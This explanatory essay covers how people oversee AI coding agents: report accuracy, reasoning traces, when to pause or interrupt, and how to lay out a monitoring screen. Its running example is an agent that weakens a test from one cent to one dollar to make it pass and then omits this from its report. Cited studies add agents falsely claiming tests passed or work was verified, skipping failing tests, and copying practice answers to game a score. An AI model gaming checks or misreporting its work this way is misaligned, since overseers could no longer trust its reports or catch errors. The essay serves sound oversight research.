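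The study does not establish how often the agents' claims are true. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model agreed with the human coder only 56% of the time and far too often judged claims to be supported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. In one hand-checked example, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through test files but never run a test. In another, an agent reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, although the log ended before any such step.

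A true conclusion can also come with a false account of how the agent checked it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, describes an agent that found the right title of an essay but falsely claimed to have independently verified all the details. The researchers asked AI models to find errors in this run, and many reported none, apparently because the final answer was correct. The invoice agent's report is no more helpful, even though its claim that the test now passes is true. The log confirms that claim, so a tool that checked reports against logs would find nothing wrong.

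Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had announced. The researchers scored each report by how closely its sequence of actions matched the plan, minus how closely it matched the log. The median score was exactly zero, so reports overall were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55).

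Part of that correlation comes from how the researchers defined the score. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Scores can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, which would produce some correlation even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The positive scores among the sessions that departed furthest are better evidence, but they are very coarse because each report has only four claims.

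If the tendency is real, it would matter most in runs like the invoice example. An agent that announced the plan "find the fault, repair the code, run the tests" would probably report those three steps and leave out its change to the test, which was never part of the plan. A programmer could guard against this by comparing the plan with the log, starting with actions that don't match any planned step.

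### What readers understand of an agent's reasoning

If the final report lacks detail, the programmer could learn a good deal from the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. A line such as "the one-cent limit is too strict" just before action 47 would show her where to look. But she might also assume it explains why the agent changed the test, and people seem to be poor at judging which parts of an AI's reasoning affect what comes next.

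*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later sentence depends on in an AI model's reasoning. Two models wrote out their reasoning while solving simple arithmetic problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one. Eighty people then read the reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences a given sentence depended on.

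Readers were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither education nor experience with AI made a measurable difference. Taking longer over a question didn't help either. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task is so hard. The model has to work out the total distance a man runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers had to say which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next line with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. But the obvious choice is the sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem.

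The example also suggests that the test is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems. The two versions of the sentence do the calculation in a slightly different order, but either could lead to the right total. The readers failed to predict how the model would continue its text, but they may still have understood why it gave its answer. Results also varied between models, from 38% correct for DeepSeek-R1 to 21% for Qwen3. The researchers tested single sentences in school arithmetic, whereas an agent's decision to edit a file may depend on many sentences and on the results of its commands.

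It is still a good reason not to treat reasoning as a reliable record of causes. Palod and colleagues found that readers rated the full reasoning and its summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the AI had reached its answer. The programmer can more safely use the reasoning as a list of claims to check. She can check the claim that "the one-cent limit is too strict" by asking whether customers' invoices have to be right to the cent. If they do, the agent's edit to the test is wrong, whether or not that claim caused it.

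## When to pause the agent or interrupt the person

A summary can help a programmer stop a bad action only if she reads it in time. If the agent pauses for her, its designers have to decide where in its run to pause and when in her own work to interrupt her. These choices can conflict, because the agent may finish a phase while she is halfway through writing an email. Psychologists have tested where to put breaks in films, and computer scientists have tested when to interrupt people doing office tasks, but there is much less evidence from people overseeing agents.

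### Where to put a break

In *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017) tested whether marking event boundaries helps people remember a film. They used Sargent and colleagues' films of everyday activities, so they knew where viewers tended to see coarse boundaries. In one version, the film slowed to half speed at each boundary, then froze for a second while a bell rang and a red arrow pointed to the object in use. A second version had the same cues midway between boundaries, and a third had none. After a film with cues, viewers also saw a slideshow of the frozen frames.

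The 98 participants then wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 37% of the actions at event boundaries when the cues marked those boundaries, 31% when the cues came in the middle of events and 27% when there were no cues. A second experiment, with 80 people, left out the arrow and added a fast-forward review to the film without cues, to make the comparison fairer. The results were similar: 36%, 30% and 28%. In the first experiment, cues also helped people recognise stills from the films, but they did not reliably do so in the second.

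Cues at boundaries helped people recall what happened at those boundaries, but made no reliable difference to their recall of actions that neither version had marked. Pausing the invoice agent at each phase boundary might therefore help the programmer remember that it reproduced the failure, edited the code and then ran tests. It probably wouldn't help her remember action 47, which falls in the middle of a phase.

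Longer breaks seem to do more harm when they come at the wrong point. In *Temporal Accent Structure and the Remembering of Filmed Narratives*, Boltz (1992) had 100 students watch a 40- to 45-minute instalment of a television spy series. Some watched it without interruption, while others had three or six commercial breaks of at least two minutes each, either between major episodes of the story or within them. Students recalled the story best with breaks between episodes, less well with no breaks, and worst with breaks within episodes. Both effects were stronger with six breaks than with three. Students also added an average of 1.75 false details each when breaks came within episodes, compared with 1.3 with no breaks and 0.4 with breaks between episodes.

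The two experiments had different results for breaks in the middle of an event, perhaps because the breaks themselves differed. Gold and colleagues froze the film for a second and left the viewer looking at it, whereas Boltz filled two minutes with something unrelated. Gold and colleagues suggest that a chance to take stock may help at any point, although they didn't test pauses at random points or at moments viewers chose. If this carries over to agents, a badly timed pause would do little harm as long as the programmer spends it looking at the agent's work. It would be worse if she left mid-phase to do something else and then had to resume following the agent.

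Both experiments tested only memory, so the best place for a pause that helps someone catch an error may be different.

### When to interrupt someone's own work

A programmer who has given an agent a task often does other work until the agent needs her input. A breakpoint is a moment between two units of that work when an interruption causes little disruption, such as just after she sends an email.

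Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, measured how much the timing of an interruption matters. Twelve people planned routes on a map, edited a document and sorted emails, and an experimenter interrupted them with a news article that needed a title. The researchers had earlier used pupil size to estimate how hard people were thinking at each point in these tasks. In the editing task, the best moment to interrupt was after the last edit and before saving, and the worst was after the person had placed the cursor but before they typed the change.

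| When the interruption came | Average time to resume the task | Average annoyance rating |
|---|---|---|
| At the point of least mental effort | 2.1 seconds | 1.69 |
| At the point of most mental effort | 6.7 seconds | 2.07 |
| At a random moment | 5.7 seconds | 2.35 |
| No interruption | – | 1.26 |

People resumed about three times faster when interrupted at the best moment than at the worst. They also found interruptions at the best moment less annoying, though with only 12 people, the differences in annoyance between the three kinds of interruption fell just short of statistical significance. The best moment was typically only a few seconds from the others, so it can be worth holding a message briefly.

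The worst moments in this experiment were also boundaries between steps. Between placing the cursor and typing, a person has to keep in mind what they are about to type. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), the same researchers interrupted another 12 people at many kinds of boundaries and built a model to predict how long they would take to resume. The model used the size of the units on either side of the boundary, how much the person had to remember across it, and how difficult the next step was. It also predicted the time to resume reasonably well for new tasks.

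*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that detects breakpoints and holds notifications until one occurs. It distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be the switch from editing code to compiling it, a medium one the switch between source files, and a coarse one the switch from programming to a media player. Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments had found that interruptions were less disruptive at coarser breakpoints. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that software has trouble telling the sizes apart, but that notifications timed to breakpoints still reduced frustration.

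An email notification can wait for a coarse breakpoint, but an agent that needs an answer must either pause or continue without one. If the invoice agent continued, it would take ten more actions for every minute the software delayed its question. Continuing may be fine while an agent is only reading code. If the agent is about to delete a database, the software can still hold the question until the programmer finishes her email, as long as the agent pauses until she answers.

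Asking less often would probably save more time than asking at better moments. By the averages above, the programmer would lose about 23 seconds getting back to work after four questions at random moments, and about 8 seconds after four well-timed ones. After sixty questions at random moments, she would lose more than five and a half minutes, not counting the time spent answering. These averages come from simple tasks, and getting back into difficult programming work could take much longer.

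In a more recent study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 developers used an AI assistant at work that offered to improve their code without being asked. Over five days, they opened 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes. When offers came after they had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% and actively dismissed 62%.

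Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because a commit is a natural breakpoint and puts people in a reviewing frame of mind. But someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of it, whatever the timing, and one participant said the offers felt "like advertisement". The developers could also ignore the offers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge an agent's requests for approval more carefully just after a commit.

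### Waits too long to watch and too short to leave

When the agent needs the programmer, she is often just waiting for it and doing no other work. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this kind of waiting a micro-wait in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and 11 said they switched to other work while they waited. Seven also mentioned using their phones or social media.

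Neither watching nor leaving worked well. People who watched found the traces too dense to pick out the important decisions, and one said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Those who left didn't know when to come back, since a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict how long a wait would be, but its predictions weren't accurate enough to use. People who leave also can't turn their attention completely to something else, because they have to keep checking whether the agent has finished or got stuck.

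The researchers therefore built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's chat in the same browser tab. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, along with ideas worth exploring. The user can ask Sidecar questions or draft the next instruction there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work itself.

Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos with AI and the other half built small web tools. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

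| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented | 6 | 3 |
| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

Sidecar helped people keep up with the agent, but they found it much more mentally demanding. Some of this demand was extra thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. In interviews, they also said it took effort to deal with suggestions that ran too far ahead. One was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions arrived while they were still following up the last one. Another felt they had to make small and big decisions at the same time. Participants rated Sidecar as a whole, so the ratings don't show how much of the extra demand came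 from these suggestions. Participants were also still learning the tool, which may have added to the demand.

Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one interrupted it as a result. This is the most promising result for oversight, but the study didn't measure whether people caught more errors overall. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they may have been less likely to notice anything Sidecar left out.

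In the invoice run, Sidecar could list "raised the allowed error from one cent to one dollar" soon after action 47, since it typically generated text in about a second and a half. The agent would keep running, so the programmer would have to notice the new line herself. Listing decisions this way suits those she can easily reverse later, but the agent should stop and wait for her before making the few she can't.

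### How often to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how many times an agent should stop for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When the result was wrong, people usually stepped through the agent's actions from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

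Checking more often takes time, but it leaves less to search and redo when something goes wrong. For any stretch of work between checks, the trade-off is roughly:

expected time = time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work)

The researchers' model works backwards from the end of a task to find the set of checks with the lowest total time. A simplified version for the invoice run shows how the best choice depends on the agent. It assumes that the five phases are equally long, that checking a phase or the final result takes 30 seconds, that checking a single action takes 15 seconds, and that the agent takes six seconds to redo an action. The table leaves out the chance of a second error and the time to correct an error, which is about the same whenever the programmer finds it.

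| When she checks | Expected time if 1 action in 100 goes wrong | Expected time if 1 in 1,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| After every phase | 3.8 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Only at the end | 5.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Checking after every phase is best for the less reliable agent, and checking only at the end is best for the more reliable one. Checking every action is far slower in both cases.

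Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, making errors copied from real agents. Participants took about 14% less time with the checks chosen by the model than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the model's checks. The saving could disappear with an agent that rarely fails, as it does in the right-hand column of the table.

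The model has two weaknesses that matter for action 47. It counts only time, so it gives an error that wipes out customers' records no more weight than a typing mistake that takes equally long to fix. It also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but in the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. Once someone approves a step, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct too. If the programmer approved the testing phase without noticing action 47, software based on this model would never send her back to it.

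### Four policies for the invoice run

The next table compares four policies by when the programmer could first see action 47. The assumptions are that she takes 15 seconds to answer a request about one action and 30 seconds to review a phase, and that the agent waits each time. The table leaves out her reading of the final report, which is the same under every policy.

| When the agent asks | Pauses during the run | Time spent answering | First chance to see action 47 |
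|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 60 | 15 minutes | Before it happens, at 16:06 |
| At phase boundaries | 4 | 2 minutes | Eight actions later, at 7:00 |
| Before irreversible actions | 0 | None | After the run, at 6:00 |
| Only at the end | 0 | None | After the run, at 6:00 |

Of these policies, only asking before every action could stop action 47 before it changes the test. But the programmer would already have answered 46 requests, which would make her less likely to refuse the next one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught very few dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts.

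If the agent paused at phase boundaries, she would see the change after action 55, before the agent writes its report. That is late but probably not too late, since no customer has received a wrong invoice. The notice at the pause needs to include the edit, which "testing finished, all tests pass" would leave out. The agent should also stop at that point rather than just show a small icon, which is easy to miss at an event boundary.

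In this run, asking only before irreversible actions is no different from asking only at the end. Every action is easy to undo, so the agent never asks. The policies would differ if the agent went on to release the new invoice software to customers. It would then have to ask first, but by that time the test would be passing and the release would look safe. A reversible action can cause irreversible harm later by removing the evidence that would have led someone to refuse. No study seems to have tested how well people oversee agents that ask only before irreversible actions.

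A more specific rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before changing any existing test, would work better here. The agent would pause once, at 4:36, and the programmer would spend perhaps 15 seconds on the request. As the only request, it would also stand out. She would still have to know that the invoice total must be right to the cent, so the request should show the old limit, the new limit and the failure the test originally caught.

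But this rule was written with action 47 in mind. It would miss other kinds of error, and on a project where tests often need updating, it would produce many requests about harmless changes. A reasonable starting point would be to combine it with pauses at phase boundaries and before irreversible actions. In the invoice run, that would mean five pauses and a little over two minutes of the programmer's time. The pauses between phases would give her a chance to catch problems that no rule covers.

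### Slowing the agent down

An agent could also work more slowly, so the programmer can keep up without having to answer anything. Pu and colleagues mention earlier studies in which deliberate delays encouraged people to reflect and made them less likely to over-rely on AI. The effect on people monitoring agents seems to be untested.

If the programmer needs 15 seconds to check each action, the invoice agent would have to act every 15 seconds instead of every 6, and the run would take 15 minutes instead of 6. Slowing only the 13 actions that change files would add about two minutes. She would still have 15 seconds to look at action 47, and it would keep unread edits from accumulating between 2:48 and 4:00.

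The film experiments give some support to slowing the agent only at certain points. Gold and colleagues slowed their films for only a few seconds at a time. In Hard and colleagues' slideshow study, lingering at event boundaries was associated with better recall. These results support giving people extra time at boundaries, but the programmer also needs it at action 47, so the software would have to slow down for file changes as well.

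Slowing the agent also makes the wait longer, and people often leave during waits. If the programmer switches to her email out of boredom, she may see less of the run than she would have at full speed. A pause is safer in this respect because the agent does nothing until she returns.

The agent could instead work at full speed on a separate copy of the project, and the software could hold back the changes until she had reviewed them. Checking everything would still take her 15 minutes, but the agent could start another task after six minutes.

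## How to lay out an oversight screen

Even when an agent times its pauses well, the programmer still has to find what matters on the screen. The 60 actions of the invoice run, with their results and file changes, won't fit on one screen in readable type, so she has to switch between views, such as a list of phases and a single edit. Each switch replaces some of what she was looking at, as a cut does in a film.

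### From film cuts to control rooms

In 1978, the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks described how film cuts affect the way people look at the screen. Viewers look around most actively just after a cut, then less once they have taken in the new shot. Hochberg and Brooks called the viewer's drive to keep looking for information "visual momentum". Film-makers can sustain it by cutting to something new.

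David Woods, who worked on nuclear control rooms, borrowed the term in 1984 and changed its meaning. Bennett and Flach explain in *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) that he used "visual momentum" to mean the extent to which an interface helps people move between the pieces of information they need. When it is high, an operator who switches from a diagram of a cooling system to a graph of its temperature immediately sees how the two are related, instead of having to stop and work out what she is looking at.

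Bennett and Flach apply the idea to moves between screens, between displays on one screen, and within a single display such as a graph. Someone overseeing agents makes all three kinds of move when she switches from one agent to another, looks from a summary to the log, and searches a file for the changed line.

When people attend to the display itself, they have less attention for the task. *Using Film Cutting Techniques in Interface Design* (May, Barnard and Dean, 2003) describes an experiment by Kraft in which viewers who were asked to count a film's cuts could do so, but remembered less of what happened in the film.

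Nuclear plant operators face the same problem. In older control rooms, they walked along large boards where every gauge had its own place. Computerised control rooms replace the boards with a few screens, so operators see only a small part of the plant's information at a time, which engineers call the keyhole effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators how they found their way around one system with more than 1,100 displays.

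The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) draws on published research, interviews, two simulator studies and visits to seven industrial facilities. It reports that finding and arranging displays took operators' attention away from running the plant. Busy operators often used whatever was already on the screen instead of looking for better displays. Some did this even when they weren't busy, perhaps because they didn't know where the information was or how to get to it. The report found very few studies that had examined the problem directly, but its findings suggest that people overseeing agents may never open important information, even when it is only one click away.

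### Overviews, landmarks, overlap and fixed positions

Woods suggested several ways to increase visual momentum. The table applies four of them to the invoice run.

| Technique | Example | What it spares the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | A list of the five phases that stays on the screen | Remembering which part of the run she is looking at |
| Landmarks | A clear mark at each failed test | Searching line by line for a place she has seen before |
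| Overlapping views | Action 47 appears with actions 46 and 48 on either side | Working out how a new view connects to the last one |
| Fixed positions | File changes always appear in the same panel | Searching the screen after every change |

An overview orients the viewer, as an establishing shot does in a film. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000) lists the lack of an overview among the known problems of control-room displays. The evidence that overviews help is mixed. Large overview displays may not improve operators' general awareness of what a plant is doing, but people have answered specific questions about the plant faster with such a display present.

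Fixed positions let operators scan a whole board quickly and recognise familiar patterns. Operators with computer screens sometimes keep certain displays in the same places to get the same benefit. Research on other large visual displays suggests that people can learn where items are and return to them quickly if the items don't move. If the programmer filtered the invoice log to show only edits, action 47 would move up next to action 40. Greying out the other actions would make the edits just as easy to see without moving anything.

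A fisheye view is meant to combine overview and detail by enlarging whatever the user points at and shrinking the rest. But items move as they grow, which makes them harder to click.

Any highlighted item can become a landmark, even if the designer didn't intend it. Mairena, Uddin and Gutwin point out in *Accidental Landmarks* that people may use highlighted points to remember where nearby items are, and then have trouble if the highlighting disappears. So once the programmer has dealt with a warning about one of the agent's actions, the screen should dim the warning rather than remove it.

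Some film theorists also advise overlap, which means repeating a little of the action after a cut to give viewers time to reorient themselves. The viewers tested by Hecht and Kalkofen preferred cuts that left a little out, but their preference isn't a good reason to avoid overlap in a log. Film viewers can fill a short gap because they see the movement continue, whereas a reader who jumps straight to action 47 may not know that a test has just failed.

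### Where people look after the screen changes

May and colleagues studied a more specific technique they call collocation, which means placing what the viewer should look at next close to where she is already looking. If a film cuts from a man firing a gun to his victim falling at the same spot on the screen, viewers immediately see who was shot. If the victim falls on the other side, they first have to search the picture and may look at a bystander instead.

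Computer programs often ignored this principle. When someone clicked on a detail in the corner of an image to enlarge it, most graphics programs moved the detail to the centre of the screen, leaving the user looking at something else.

To find out whether film-makers use collocation, the researchers tracked the eyes of five students throughout *The Mask of Zorro*, which has 1,916 cuts in 132 minutes. They analysed data from only four, because the fifth's recorded gaze too often fell outside the picture. They sorted the cuts into ten classes and predicted which would use collocation. Viewers' eyes should stay roughly where they are after a cut that uses it, but move in a burst soon after one that doesn't.

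| Class of cut | What the new shot shows | Cuts analysed | Collocation predicted? | Burst of eye movement after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | A closer or wider view of the same thing | 54 | Yes | None found |
| Following | A moving person or object from another position | 276 | Yes | None found |
| Result | The effect of an action in the last shot | 61 | Yes | 280–440 milliseconds |
| Topical | Something the last shot led viewers to expect | 341 | Yes | 120–280 milliseconds |
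| Over the shoulder | What a character sees, with the character's back in view | 26 | Yes | 120–280 milliseconds |
| Conversation | Another speaker | 560 | No | 120–200 milliseconds |
| Subjective | What a character sees, without the character | 142 | No | 120–280 milliseconds |
| Previous | A view from a moment ago | 149 | No | 120–200 milliseconds |
| End of scene | A new scene | 27 | No | 200–280 milliseconds |
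| Novel | Something viewers had no reason to expect | 95 | No | None found |

Six classes of cut fitted the predictions, but topical, over-the-shoulder and novel cuts did not. Result cuts were ambiguous because viewers' eyes moved, but late. The researchers also counted how often viewers' eyes moved more than 1.5 degrees within 240 milliseconds of a cut. By that measure, only over-the-shoulder and novel cuts did not fit the predictions.

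In over-the-shoulder cuts, the character's back fills part of the picture, which may leave film-makers too little room to put the next object where viewers are looking. The exception for novel cuts is more useful for oversight. Viewers' eyes mostly stayed where they were across these cuts, although May and colleagues had expected film-makers to put the next object elsewhere so that viewers wouldn't connect two unrelated things. The researchers suggest that people don't search for something they don't expect, so it has to appear where they are already looking.

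People can cope with a change of position if they know where to look next. After cuts in filmed conversations, viewers moved their eyes so soon that they must have used information from before the cut, such as a speaker finishing a sentence. A programmer who expects a test result can easily find it in a side panel if it always appears there. She doesn't expect the agent to make the test easier to pass, so a warning about that should appear beside the line she is reading.

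The film study is limited evidence because it had only four viewers and one film. The researchers didn't alter any cuts or measure how well viewers understood them, so the study can't show that collocation improves understanding. They also tested no interfaces. They inferred their advice about where to place windows and enlarged details from the film study and a theory of how people process scenes, and they suggest eye-tracking experiments to check it.

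May and colleagues' advice to show one view at a time is also debatable. An earlier design for a map on a small screen gave two thirds of the space to an overview and the rest to a close-up, and they argue against this since nobody can concentrate on both at once. But someone comparing two things has to go back and forth between them. Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*, model the time this takes and emphasise how little people can hold in visual memory. Suppose the programmer needs six looks to compare the old test with the new one. If switching views takes two seconds and a glance a third of a second, the comparison takes 12 seconds with one view at a time and 2 seconds with both side by side. Switching is fine for reading a single action, but the two versions of a changed file should appear together.

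### Screens for following agents

Researchers have begun to build screens for agents' work. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns the raw record of a run, which is hard for people to analyse, into a visual form that developers and researchers can navigate and annotate. Annotations could help oversight because a reviewer could mark an error for the next person. However, the tool doesn't let anyone redirect an agent that is still working.

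*AgentGUI* describes a screen for watching and redirecting agents. The screen shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens tabs for the agent's activity, its task, its files and its technical messages. The activity tab offers several views of the same run, including a feed that separates reasoning from actions and a chart of how long the agent spent on each part of the work.

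The researchers compared this screen with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent they used. Eight participants each reviewed two recorded runs, one on each screen. In one task, the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it improved the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. For each run, participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did, where the time went, which files it produced, what commands it ran and what went wrong.

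Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. One person's score of 50% pulled the dashboard average down, but the other seven still averaged about 84%.

AgentGUI reduced answer times most for questions about output files (by 74 seconds) and about how time was used (by 59 seconds). Both screens contained the same information, but dashboard users had to work out the use of time from message timestamps, while AgentGUI showed it in a chart. The statistical test compares each person's two results, and its p-value of 0.008 for the questions about time is the lowest possible with eight people, which implies that all eight answered them faster with AgentGUI. This is good evidence that information people often need should have its own place on the screen, although the participants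 were few and fairly similar to one another.

The study is weaker evidence about catching errors, because participants were looking up answers to set questions, with guidance on where to find them. In one of the recorded runs, the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into the instructions it was supposed to improve, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. An experiment could set people a harder task by showing them this run without any hints and checking whether they notice the cheating.

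### Organising a trace by what the user delegated

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a screen should organise an agent's work by how its actions relate to the user's request. A screen can make a log easier to search without showing this relationship.

A study that began with 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents found 23 kinds of failure in how agents carry out delegated work, such as ignoring instructions or claiming to have done something they hadn't. One kind closely resembles action 47. In one example, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

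The researchers then had 73 experienced users rate written examples of these failures, five kinds each. Users tended to expect the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). These are opinions about written examples, and people may judge a failure to be more serious because it is hidden. Users who had experienced a failure themselves rated it as less serious and generally easier to notice than those who hadn't.

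People's memories are also a poor guide to what a screen should warn about. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apologies, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated this failure had experienced it. A designer who asked users what to flag would get a short list, so it would be better to show them examples first.

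Mittal and colleagues recommend that an oversight screen preview the agent's work before a run, so the user can correct how the agent has interpreted the task. During the run, the screen would group actions by goals and sub-goals and highlight changes to what the user and agent had agreed. Afterwards, it would show evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. Mittal and colleagues didn't build or test such a screen.

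Grouping actions by goal wouldn't be enough for the invoice run, because action 47 has the same apparent goal as the test runs around it. The action stands out only if the screen also records limits on how the agent may reach the goal, such as leaving the tests alone. Users often don't think to state such limits. A preview could help by listing the files the agent expects to change, so the programmer could rule out changes to the tests.

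### A screen for the invoice run

The top section of a screen for the invoice run could show what the programmer delegated. It would contain the summary by requirement, with two of the three still marked unknown, and the agent's assumption about the one-cent limit.

A warning directly below reads "Test changed at action 47: allowed error raised from 1 cent to 1 dollar". The old and new lines of the test appear side by side, and the programmer doesn't have to click to see them. During the run, the warning would first appear beside the line the programmer was reading, then move to this fixed place and stay there.

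The five phases come next, in order, one line each. New phases appear at the bottom so that the earlier ones never move. If the programmer clicks "Running tests", its 15 actions open underneath, with a mark beside action 47. Clicking an action shows its command, result and file changes in place, with the neighbouring actions still visible. A panel on the right always lists every changed file.

The table gives the reasons for each choice.

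| Part of the screen | Finding behind it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions at the top | People recognised more wrong answers with them than with a flowchart, though a later screen that used them brought no clear gain | People checking a web agent |
| Phases always visible | An overview can help people answer specific questions | Control rooms alone |
| Phases and panels in fixed positions | Operators can scan a fixed layout quickly | Control rooms and other visual displays |
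| Actions open where the programmer clicked | Viewers' eyes stay in place when a film cuts to a detail | Film alone |
| Separate list of changed files | People found output files faster when these had their own tab | People looking up facts in agents' runs |
| Changed test visible without a click | Operators often don't open displays they need | Control rooms alone |
| New warning beside the line she is reading | Viewers' eyes stay in place when a film cuts to something unexpected | Film alone |
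| Warning fades but stays after review | People may use highlighted items as landmarks | Other visual displays |

The changed test therefore gets the most prominent place for reasons that nobody has tested on people overseeing agents. The choice still seems sensible because a false alarm would take up only a few seconds of the programmer's time.

Software would also have to fill in the status of each requirement. *AgentGUI* includes an automated manager that divides a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the log and files, and can send the agent back to work. In 50 runs with each of four model sizes, one round of checking raised the share of work completed by 6 to 34 percentage points. But the score counted only whether the required files existed. The invoice run had no missing files, so a manager would have to take into account the purpose of the test.

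The layout would need changes for longer runs. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a timeline of the invoice run could give each of the 60 actions 32 pixels, but the 4,200 actions of an overnight run would get less than half a pixel each. The programmer would need phases within phases, and a warning inside a closed phase would have to stay visible. If the agent changed a test as often as in the invoice run, once every 60 actions, the overnight run would produce 70 warnings. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take 17 and a half minutes, so the screen would have to group similar changes or show the riskiest ones first.

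Researchers could fairly easily test the most important layout choice, which is whether to show changes immediately or behind a click. They could give two groups of programmers the same finished runs, some with a harmful change to a test and some with a justified one, and require only the second group to click to see each change. If the control-room finding carries over to agents, the second group would miss more of the harmful changes because many of its members would never click. Researchers could use the justified changes to check whether showing changes immediately also leads people to reject good work.
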